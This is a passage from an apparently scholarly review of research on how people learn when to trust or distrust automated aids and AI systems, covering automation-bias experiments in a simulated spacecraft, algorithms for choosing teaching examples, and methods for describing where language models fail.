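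Each participant next rated 15 predictions. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a heat map of the areas that had most influenced that score, and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those the system had learned from. The researchers included cases where these signals conflicted, such as a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 with a reliability score of only 11. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The best estimators earned a £1.50 bonus. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any predictions, so the study measured trust but did not directly measure reliance. They never learned the true diagnoses.

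Whether people saw positive or negative examples made no detectable difference. Only the introduction that demonstrated the system's limitations differed consistently from showing no examples, and it raised trust. People who had seen how easily the system could be thrown off rated their trust in its predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who had seen no examples. The openness may have reassured them. But average trust was also somewhat higher in the other groups that saw examples, though not significantly, so people may simply have responded to getting more information.

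Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's actual performance. They measured performance in several ways, including the share of that person's 15 cases that the system got right. Each person received one of five packages of cases, and the system performed better on some packages than on others. For trust in individual predictions, the package explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, averaged over the performance measures, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. They concluded that the predictions people see while using the system matter far more than anything shown to them beforehand.

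Part of that 31% may come from the way they calculated the score. Suppose the system is right on 60% of the cases in one package and 75% in another, and every participant rates every prediction at 70. Everyone with the first package is then 10 points out, and everyone with the second is 5 points out. The package explains all the variation in calibration, even though nobody has noticed anything about the system. In the ratings themselves, the package explained only 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, so the cases people saw and the introduction they received had similarly small effects. People's general readiness to trust AI was a more consistent influence.

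The study also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though its statistical models of calibration over time gave no usable results. Participants had little to learn from, because they never found out which predictions were wrong and could notice only that some looked less certain than others. The study is good evidence that a couple of examples of confident or hesitant predictions have little effect on trust, but examples marked as right and wrong might have more.

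### Practising with a system that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the more demanding approach, in which people operate a system and have to deal with its failures. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. They spent a four-hour first session learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session, they received an automated aid that sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair.

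The students could check the aid at any time by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see its reading for ten seconds. They also had other work, including recording a reading every minute, so it was tempting to rely on the aid without checking it.

The aid could fail in two ways. If it raised no alarm, a student who was not watching would miss the fault, which researchers call an omission error. If it named the wrong fault, a student who trusted it would order the wrong repair, which they call a commission error. Commission errors are over-reliance in the usual sense, and so are omission errors if one treats the aid's silence as a suggestion that nothing is wrong.

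The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid dealt correctly with all ten faults for half of the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten for the other half. To make sure these students knew about the two misses, they kept a record of the faults they found, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

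The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Readings requested per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
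| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had practiced with missed alarms did much better at the first real miss. They had been checking the readings about a third more often while everything seemed normal, and most of them noticed the fault themselves.

The groups were tiny, however. The study recruited 24 students and analysed 23, and the percentages for the first miss correspond to 2 of 11 trained students and 8 of 10 others. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 52% for the trained students and about 44% to 97% for the others.

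By the second miss, the gap between the groups had nearly disappeared. The students who had only been warned had now experienced a real failure, and they seem to have learned from it what the others had learned in training. So the training helped by preparing students for the first failure. That preparation matters more in a spacecraft or a hospital, where the first failure may be the one that does the harm, than in sorting emails, where someone can learn from a missed meeting without serious consequences.

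All the students had the warning, so the experiment shows what experience adds to a warning, not what a warning achieves alone. The warning was also vague, and the students who had nothing else saw the aid succeed ten times out of ten in training, which contradicted it. A standard way to estimate a failure rate from a few observations is to add one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. By that method, a student who had seen two misses in ten would estimate 3 in 12, or 25%, and a student who had seen none would estimate 1 in 12, or about 8%. The aid's actual rate in the test was 2 in 14, or 14%. Some of what the trained students gained may have been just a better idea of how often the aid failed, which the experimenters could have told them in a sentence. The students might not have believed it, though, since the gauge did little to change people's expectations of the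 email assistant.

### Each kind of failure needs its own practice

Training with missed alarms had no measurable effect on how the students handled the false diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 accepted it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. On the first nine faults, the students who later rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair, while those who later accepted it had checked 49%. How thoroughly students checked diagnoses was unrelated to how closely they watched for missed alarms.

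The same group had run a companion experiment, also with 24 participants, in which the training failures were false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that it produced the opposite pattern. People who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures were possible, but they did not look at the readings any more often when the aid gave no alarm.

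The two experiments also differed in how many people accepted a false diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report 21% in the companion experiment and 75% in the one with missed alarms. Only the companion experiment trained anyone to expect false diagnoses, but that training can't fully explain the gap. The 21% represents five of 24 people. Even if all five came from the half without such training, the rate in that half would be only about 40%, so something else about the two experiments must have differed as well.

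The trained students had good reason to keep trusting the diagnoses. All eight of the aid's diagnoses in training were correct, and in the test it gave eleven more correct ones before the false one. A student who concluded that the alarm was unreliable but the diagnoses were sound had read the evidence correctly. This is specificity in Lee and See's sense, and it lets people keep using the parts of a system that work. Its drawback is that users are unprepared for failures that never occurred in training.

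The claim that the effect is specific rests partly on finding no difference between two groups of about a dozen people, which is weak evidence that no difference exists. With groups of that size and an acceptance rate of 74%, the margin of error on the difference is around 36 percentage points, so training with missed alarms could have cut acceptance of false diagnoses by a quarter or more without the experiment detecting it. The mirror-image result makes the claim more believable than either study could alone, though the companion experiment's finding about silent periods came from an exploratory analysis. Bahner and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Muir and Moray (1996), in which distrust spread from one function of a system to others.

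A later experiment combined both kinds of failure and left more time between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated control task. The automation was fully reliable for some, misdiagnosed faults for others, and failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that failed in both ways. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a false diagnosis, as the Berlin results would predict. With all groups combined, misdiagnoses led to many more errors than misses did. Training also left the groups with different levels of trust in the automation, but those differences disappeared during the test.

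False diagnoses are therefore harder to deal with than missed alarms. The operator has to notice that the aid's explanation is wrong and discard it, whereas an operator who is watching the readings when the aid misses a fault has no wrong explanation to reject. If there is time to practise with only one kind of failure, these results favour false diagnoses, at least where both kinds would do similar damage.

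Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should cover every function of a system and the ways each can fail. Newer AI systems also fail in different ways. For example, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan can mark a harmless spot or miss a tumour. A radiologist who has practised only with false marks may learn to question each mark but still pay too little attention to the rest of the image. Likewise, someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact in a summary may start checking every fact in its summaries but never look for omissions.

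The rule is easier to follow for a spacecraft's life-support aid, which has two functions and a known list of faults, than for a chatbot, whose users may ask it anything. Users cannot practise with every kind of chatbot failure, and Vafa and colleagues' survey suggests that trainers cannot count on one failure to represent many others. Trainers therefore have to concentrate on the failures that are common or serious, and others will still surprise users.

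### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Two years after the Berlin training experiment, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) seemed to rule out the whole approach. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the habit of not monitoring or checking a system that usually works. Manzey had helped run the Berlin experiments, so he knew that training had reduced some errors.

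The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated entirely. In the Berlin experiment, practice with missed alarms cut the share of students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed from 80% to 18%, but 18% is still a serious problem in a life-support system. The review's case looks stronger on instructions. Every student had heard that the aid might fail, yet most of those who had only this warning overlooked the first fault it missed.

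A larger Berlin experiment shows how much experience can achieve and why some errors persist despite it. In *Misuse of automation*, published in the same year as the review, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey recruited 88 engineering students for a version of the same spacecraft simulation. The students first had to pass a test in finding faults by hand. The researchers then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

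For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the working session was false. Students who accepted it could still find out it was wrong, because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final false one. Of the 44 students who had already seen a false diagnosis, 2 (4.5%) followed the final one, compared with 9 (20.4%) of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final one made no significant difference.

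This is the best evidence in the series that encountering a wrong suggestion reduces over-reliance on later ones, but it is not conclusive. If one more student in the first group had followed the final diagnosis, the difference would not have been significant on the same statistical test. The failure also came at the start of actual use, not in training, so the experiment does not show that people carry the lesson from training into use. The 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues includes an experiment with the same aim and conclusions, which appears to be a fuller account of this one rather than a replication.

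Among students in the longer sessions, an early false diagnosis sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Throughout the session, they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had not met a failure. A researcher using only trust questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure was wearing off.

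Eleven students followed the final false diagnosis, and Reichenbach and colleagues asked them immediately afterwards what they had seen. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had looked at every relevant reading, which showed that the diagnosis was wrong. Four of these five could not correctly report what they had looked at, and three of them said that nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason.

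The researchers call this looking but not seeing. It helps explain why training might reduce automation bias but never remove it. Experiencing failures can persuade people to check, and these students did check, but it can't guarantee that people take in what they see, particularly after many checks in a row have confirmed that the aid was right. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also traces automation bias partly to attention, and finds that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. If that is correct, part of the remedy is to give people fewer tasks at once, or to change what they see when they check.

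### Users who cannot check

Unlike many users of AI, the Berlin students had learned to do the job by hand and could, with one click, see the readings that might expose a wrong diagnosis. After the aid failed, they could therefore keep using it and verify what it told them, which was a good alternative to distrusting it. In the 2010 experiment, they did this without taking significantly longer.

Someone who photographs a mole with a phone app and is told that it is harmless can't examine the cells. If the app has been wrong before, they can only believe it less or see a doctor. Unless they can see some warning sign in the photograph, they will do so as often when the app is right as when it is wrong. Training A in the earlier example had the same effect, making people more cautious but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The Berlin experiments could not have detected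 this, because they counted the false diagnoses that people accepted but not the correct ones that they rejected.

Differences in time and motivation also partly explain why the Berlin results contrast with the weak effects of warnings and examples. Kocielnik and colleagues' participants looked at an introduction for about 15 seconds. The Berlin students trained for hours, were paid €40 or €70, and had to repair faults when the aid failed. None of these studies compared a group shown examples with a group that experienced live failures on the same task for the same length of time, so a few hours spent studying well-chosen examples, each marked as right or wrong, might teach as much as a few hours of operating a faulty system.

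Either method would have to teach the person with the phone app when to distrust it, rather than just to be more cautious. If the app tends to fail on dark skin or on photographs taken in poor light, a few such failures could show the user when to see a doctor whatever the app says. A failure with no visible connection to the next photograph can only make the user more nervous about every photograph.

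## Choosing which correct and incorrect suggestions to show

An AI system may have made thousands of suggestions, but a new user has time to study perhaps ten. Which ten are best to show depends on whether the AI's errors follow a pattern that people can learn, and on how people apply what they have seen to new cases. Researchers have designed algorithms to choose the examples, and in simulations these do better than picking at random. Tests with people have found much smaller benefits, or none.

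### What makes errors learnable

In the assembly-line game, workers did better when one rule covered all of Marvin's errors than when two were needed. Bansal and colleagues call this parsimony, and it depends mainly on the number of separate rules. Adding a condition to a single rule, so that Marvin failed only on small red circles instead of all small circles, did not hurt workers' performance, and scores tended to rise as the errors became more specific.

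Errors also need to be consistent. The researchers varied how often Marvin failed inside its failure region, and whether it also failed elsewhere:

| Error rate inside the region | Error rate outside it | Workers' choices over the game |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Improved |
| 85% | 0% | Improved |
| 70% | 0% | Improved, but many distrusted Marvin when it was right |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed at about 50% correct |

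The last result may reflect a failure to learn, but the payoffs could also explain it. When Marvin never failed outside the region, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents each time. With a 15% error rate and a 16-cent penalty for each mistake, accepting it earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. A worker who had learned the pattern perfectly could reasonably have decided that 1 cent was not worth the risk.

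An AI may seem erratic because its errors follow a pattern in information the user can't see. If software for reading scans often fails on images from one make of scanner, a radiologist can learn this only by knowing which scanner produced each image. Trainers should therefore define failure regions by features users can see. Bansal and colleagues also advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are easier for users to learn.

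Anthis and colleagues suggest that people learn an AI's limits from fewer examples when those limits match what they already expect. Unexpected limits are still learnable if they are easy to notice. For example, people find a calculator easy to predict even though it is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In their diagram experiment, bids hardly depended on whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams, perhaps because both patterns were easy to see. They propose testing patterns that are harder to learn.

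### A model of what users remember

To choose examples by algorithm, researchers need a model of what a user will do after seeing them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, based theirs on research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. Their imagined user handles each new case in one of two ways:

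- If the case is similar enough to one or more remembered examples, the user does what those examples taught, giving more weight to the closest ones.
- If it resembles none of them, the user falls back on a prior habit, such as accepting the AI's answer when unsure of their own.

Each example has a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If the radius is too small, the user learns only about that one case, and if it is too large, the user applies the lesson to cases where it is wrong.

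The algorithm starts with past cases whose correct answers the researchers know, and labels each one with who should decide it. The label is "AI" if the AI's expected error is no greater than the user's, and "user" otherwise. For example, if the AI is wrong 30% of the time on some kind of case and the user is wrong 40% of the time, the user should follow the AI.

The algorithm then tries every case as an example, with every possible radius, and keeps the combination that would prevent the most errors. It repeats this search for the next example, given what the user has already learned. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes the best next step without planning ahead.

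A consistency condition limits how far each region can stretch. At least a share α of the cases inside must have the same label as the example at the centre. With α set to 1, a region can't contain any exceptions, and Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee:

errors prevented by the greedy set ≥ (1 − 1/e) × errors prevented by the best set of the same size

The greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each new example helps less as the set grows, and on no example undoing an earlier lesson. It also assumes that users behave as modeled and apply each lesson to exactly the range of cases set by the algorithm.

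### A selection worked by hand

Suppose an app identifies birds from photographs, and a birdwatcher is in the habit of always accepting its answer. Here are eight past photographs, ordered by brightness from 1 (very dark) to 10:

| Photograph | Brightness | App | Birdwatcher alone | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Wrong | Right | Birdwatcher |
| B | 2 | Wrong | Right | Birdwatcher |
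| C | 3 | Wrong | Right | Birdwatcher |
| D | 4 | Right | Wrong | App |
| E | 5 | Wrong | Right | Birdwatcher |
| F | 6 | Wrong | Right | Birdwatcher |
| G | 8 | Right | Wrong | App |
| H | 9 | Right | Right | App |

The birdwatcher always accepts the AI's suggestion, and so gets five photographs wrong: A, B, C, E and F. We count two photographs as similar if their brightness is close, and set α to 1.

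A region centred on A can extend as far as C before it reaches D, which the app should decide. If the birdwatcher learns to answer for themselves in that region, they get A, B and C right. A region centred on B would also correct three errors, but no other region corrects more than two. The algorithm picks A, which reduces the errors from five to two. It then picks F, whose region also includes E, and no errors remain.

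The algorithm also finds a contrasting pair for each example, with one case just inside the edge of the region and one just outside it. For A, these are C and D, two photographs that are almost equally dark, but the birdwatcher should decide C and the app should decide D. The pair is meant to show where the lesson stops applying. It also shows the user some of the app's successes, even though A and F are both failures.

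This example also shows a weakness of the strict condition. The app may have identified D by luck, yet that success splits the dark photographs into two regions. If the algorithm allowed exceptions, a single region around A could extend to F. The birdwatcher would get D wrong and the other seven right, after seeing one example instead of two. "Don't trust the app in poor light" is also much easier to remember than a rule with a gap at brightness 4. In simulations, Mozannar and colleagues found that the version without the consistency condition needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, although the guarantee no longer applies to it.

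### Teaching with the chosen examples

Showing someone a photograph and its label would not tell them how far to apply the lesson. Mozannar and colleagues therefore teach each example in four stages:

1. The user tries the case, either answering it or handing it to the AI.
2. The user gets feedback: the correct answer, the AI's answer, and who should have decided.
3. The user compares the contrasting pair and sees a list of words typical of the region.
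4. The user writes a rule saying what kind of case this is and whether to rely on the AI for it.

In the experiment, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One rule they were shown read "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography." The rules stayed on screen during the test, so people did not have to remember them.

### What happened with real users

The researchers first examined a leading question-answering model but found only a few small failure regions, so they invented an AI with clearer ones. They divided the questions into 11 topics, such as music, politics and football, and designed the AI to be always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, which made its errors easier to learn than those of most real systems would be.

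The researchers randomly assigned 150 online workers to three groups of 50. One group studied nine examples that the algorithm had chosen. The second studied 18 examples chosen with LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced an AI's answer. The second group tried nine examples, wrote lessons and then viewed the other nine, but saw no contrasting pairs or word lists. The third group received no teaching.

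Everyone then took a 15-question test on which the AI would get seven questions right and eight wrong. People could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. Unlike the two groups with teaching, the group without teaching could see the AI's answer before deciding. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

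| | Algorithm's examples | LIME's examples | No teaching, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions handed to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |
| Score on those questions | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

The group that studied the algorithm's examples did about as well overall as the group without teaching. Mozannar and colleagues count this in favour of the teaching, since the other group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. But the experiment cannot show how much the teaching helped, because it did not include a group with neither the teaching nor the AI's answers.

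The scores do allow a rough estimate of discrimination. The AI alone scored 46.7, which is seven out of 15, so its wrong answers earned nothing. The score on questions people handed over is therefore the share of those questions that the AI got right. From this and the share of questions handed over, one can work out how often people relied on the AI when it was right and when it was wrong:

| | Handed over when the AI was right | Handed over when the AI was wrong |
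|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's examples | 60% | 51% |
| LIME's examples | 47% | 44% |
| No teaching, AI's answers visible | 61% | 39% |

After studying the algorithm's examples, people still handed the AI about half of the questions it would get wrong. Someone who had learned the topics perfectly would have scored 100% and 0% on the nine topics that the examples covered.

They did score ten points higher than the group without teaching on the questions they answered themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that teaching helped people recognise when they would do better alone. But part of the gap may have come from the design. People who could see the AI's answer might press the button whenever it matched their own, because that was quicker than marking the answer in the passage. The questions left for them to answer themselves would then be the harder ones.

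### Whether learning the right lesson made the difference

The researchers read the rules that people had written, without looking at their test scores. Of the 50 people who studied the algorithm's examples, 25 had drawn the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians, and 11 wrote rules that made no sense. Those who had drawn the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest.

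People who learned the right lessons scored nine points higher, but the lessons may not have caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign people at random to learn them. Someone who reads carefully is likely both to write a better rule and to answer more questions correctly, whatever they know about the AI.

The scores support this doubt. Knowing the AI's weaknesses should mainly help people choose which questions to hand over, but people with the right lessons scored only about three points higher on the questions they handed over (53.4 against 50.0). They scored about 13 points higher on the questions they answered themselves (73.9 against 60.6). By the same estimate as before, they still handed over about 47% of the questions that the AI would get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues also note that people often did not follow their own rules.

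A better test would give correct rules to a random half of participants, which is possible if trainers rather than users write the rules.

With LIME's examples, 14 of 50 people drew the right lessons, significantly fewer than with the algorithm's examples. The comparison was randomized, so the algorithm's package of examples and teaching helped more people understand the AI. Overall scores were also 5.3 points higher with the algorithm's package, with a margin of error of about 4.8. But the two groups studied their examples in different ways, so the contrasting pairs and word lists may have mattered more than which examples were chosen.

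The researchers also gave the algorithm no information about the workers' abilities in the experiment, although it needs the user's error rate on similar cases to label who should decide a case. Their simulations suggest that this information matters a great deal. Simulated users relying on habit alone scored 16.7 points below the best possible result. Showing them 30 examples cut the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had full information about the user, but only to 13.5 when it had no information about which cases the user would get wrong.

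In the simulations, estimates of the user's error rate on each topic could be off by 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss, so a short test before training might be enough to choose better examples for each person.

### Comparing ways to select examples

A trainer without such an algorithm could choose examples at random or look for representative ones. K-medoids, a standard method for finding representative cases, divides the cases into groups and takes the most central case from each. Mozannar and colleagues compared these approaches in a simulation with photographs of ten kinds of object. The simulated user recognised six kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. Accuracy was 91.0% when the user followed habit alone and 97.9% with the best possible division of work between the user and the AI.

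| Number of examples | Greedy algorithm | Representative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.3% | 94.6% | Not reported |
| 8 | 96.4% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 96.5% | Not reported |

The greedy algorithm nearly reached its best performance with only four examples, and representative examples did as well as the algorithm by 14 examples. Careful selection therefore matters most when training is short. If users have time for dozens of examples, a varied sample may work about as well and requires no model of the user. The algorithm's modest advantage was measured in simulated users who learn exactly as it assumes.

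In an experiment with real people, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, found no clear advantage to selecting examples carefully. They trained people to spot fake hotel reviews using examples from an AI that was 86% accurate. Some participants saw ten random examples, while others saw ten chosen to cover as many of the AI's important words as possible, or ten chosen so that important words came up again after a gap. The 480 participants also included groups that had written guidelines or no training.

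Accuracy was about 60% after every kind of training, with no significant difference between them. Without guidelines, random examples were the only set that significantly beat no training. With 80 people per group judging 20 reviews each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three percentage points.

This is weak evidence about teaching people when to rely on an AI. The AI happened to be right on all the training examples, so participants never saw it make a mistake. They also took the test without the AI's advice, so the test measured how well they had learned to spot fake reviews themselves.

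### Examples that make people more suspicious

Another approach, Bayesian Teaching, chooses examples that should lead a learner to a particular conclusion. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) used it to help people predict how an AI would classify photographs. A participant might see a photograph of a barn and be asked to predict whether the AI would call it a barn or a flagpole. Some participants also saw two example photographs from each category. An algorithm had selected the examples most likely to lead a simulated learner to the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Highlights showed which parts of each photograph had influenced the AI.

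Without help, people mostly assumed the AI would see what they saw. They correctly predicted its answer in 85% of the cases it got right, but in only 33% of those it got wrong. With the selected examples and highlights, they predicted 79% and 44% correctly. Their overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%.

Most of this gain seems to have come from people becoming more suspicious of the AI, rather than better at telling when it was right. People without help expected the AI to be right in 85% of the cases where it was right and 67% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.60. With help, the figures were 79% and 56%, and d′ was about 0.65. Suspicion improved their predictions because the researchers had included twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and these rates had stayed the same, people without help would have correctly predicted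 whether it was right in 80% of cases, and people with help in only 75%.

The study also tested the examples and highlights separately. Compared with random examples, the selected ones helped people predict the AI's correct answers but made no significant difference for its errors. The highlights helped people predict errors but made them worse at predicting correct answers. The examples were photographs from the AI's training data, not records of its past successes and failures, so showing those might still help. Even if users find a set of examples helpful, researchers should check whether it helps them predict the AI's errors.

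### Whether people generalise as the model assumes

Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm relies on a computed measure of similarity, which may differ from how people see similarity. Vafa and colleagues found that people generalise from one chatbot answer to another in fairly predictable ways. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict whether seeing one answer would change a person's expectations about a second question. Given two pairs of an answer and a question, only one of which had changed someone's expectations, BERT ranked that pair higher about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right. A trainer could use such a model to choose examples that will affect how people judge the intended cases.

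Wrong answers are more likely than right ones to change people's expectations. Across random pairs of questions, the model's estimated chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Seeing one failure may therefore lead a user to doubt more cases than the trainer intended, and seeing a success does less to reassure them.

People also generalise where they shouldn't. In one case, people who saw a language model correctly track football players' positions through a series of swaps became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats such reversals as a basic feature of generative AI that can make even a very accurate system hard to use well.

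Experience with one task can also affect expectations about an unrelated one. In an experiment with 240 participants, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Within each task, they changed those beliefs less than the evidence warranted. Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, found that for most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The results may differ because Vafa's participants saw a single answer, while those in the 2026 experiment had worked through a whole task. Training chatbot users with a few examples may therefore change their expectations too little about the subject of those examples, while a long series may change their expectations about subjects where the lesson doesn't apply.

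### Finding patterns worth teaching in language models

Before selecting examples, a trainer needs to know whether a language model's errors fall into regions large enough to teach. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding this:

- Coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all its errors
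- Error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, 20 of them about probability, and gets 40 other probability questions right. The pattern then has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. A user who stops using the model for probability will avoid 20 wrong answers but lose 40 right ones.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are and how hard it is to find answers another way. In the assembly-line game, a wrong recommendation cost four times what a right one earned, so overriding Marvin was worthwhile for any kind of object with an error ratio above 0.25. If a user loses as much from missing a right answer as from accepting a wrong one, overriding is worthwhile only when the ratio exceeds 1.

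Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and looked for patterns in school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each required. GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills above the threshold, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern perfectly would get no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors. Other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns. But if better models make fewer and more scattered errors, users will learn less from examples of today's models, which are far stronger than either of these.

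Some apparent patterns are also due to chance. Suppose a model gets a random 20% of questions wrong, and a researcher sorts the questions into 50 groups of ten. One or two of those groups will probably have an error rate of 50% or more by luck. A trainer who picks the worst groups and shows examples from them would be teaching people to distrust the model for no reason.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure for catching such false patterns. JANUS takes a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the input is long, and compares the model's error rates on inputs with and without each property. In an artificial task that required looking up codes in tables, it confirmed six patterns, including that the model made more errors when the answer required more lookups. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing tool found groups of questions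 with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties Repantis had chosen to test, though others might have held up. Still, a trainer should check any suspected failure region on fresh cases before choosing examples from it.

Even when a pattern is real, users have to recognise which new questions it applies to. Stringham and colleagues tested this with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of a set of multiple-choice questions, read automatically written descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

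The gain also varied widely by subject. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, the researchers found that people had apparently matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply, which in Mozannar and colleagues' terms means giving a lesson the wrong radius.

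## Describing in words where the AI is strong and weak

A trainer who has found a region where the AI fails can tell users what the examples in it have in common, or show them the examples and let them work it out. Only half of the people who studied the 2022 algorithm's examples drew the right lessons, and people with technical training can also get it wrong.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students. In each group, a program had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the program did badly on. The researchers tested the program on new photographs that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if the program's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its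 usual level for that object.

Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The figure was 35% when students had seen a random selection of the program's errors, and 73% when they had seen groups formed by the better of two algorithms. Three students described each of the algorithms' groups, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

A description could also fit the photographs well and still be false. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of the algorithms' groups (61%). Algorithms of this kind search for errors, so they might pick out a few snowy photographs on which the program failed and leave out many on which it succeeded. A student would then wrongly conclude that the program fails on snowy photographs. A developer with thousands of labelled cases can test that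 conclusion before teaching it, which is a good reason to give users the lesson in words.

### How IntegrAI writes its lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the whole process with a system called IntegrAI. The 2022 example-selection algorithm had to assume how users normally rely on an AI, whereas IntegrAI starts by measuring it. In the main test, people judged whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. The process has four steps:

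1. **Collect decisions.** Twenty-five people judged photographs alone and then with the AI's help. The researchers recorded when they pressed a button to use the AI's answer. From decisions on 400 photographs, they estimated what people would do with the rest.
2. **Find regions.** An algorithm looks for groups of similar photographs on which people would make fewer mistakes if they followed one instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI".
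3. **Describe each region.** A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, reads captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and five from outside it, and writes a sentence that distinguishes them.
4. **Teach.** Users work through one lesson per region.

As in the 2022 algorithm, the best region is the one whose instruction would prevent the most mistakes, and a minimum share of the region's cases must call for that instruction. IntegrAI also limits the size of each region.

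The language model's first description is often incomplete. In the paper's example, the region consists of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and various kinds of weather, but not the absence of cars, because the captions listed only what was in each photograph. IntegrAI then searched for two counterexamples, the photograph outside the region that best matched the description and the one inside the region that matched it least. The photograph from outside the region showed a city street at night with many cars. After the language model was given both, it added a contrast with busy city streets, and after another round it described "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

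This refinement may usually add little. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on regions defined by a single object, such as an apple, where the right description was the object's name. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, descriptions averaged 67 without refinement and 68 after ten rounds.

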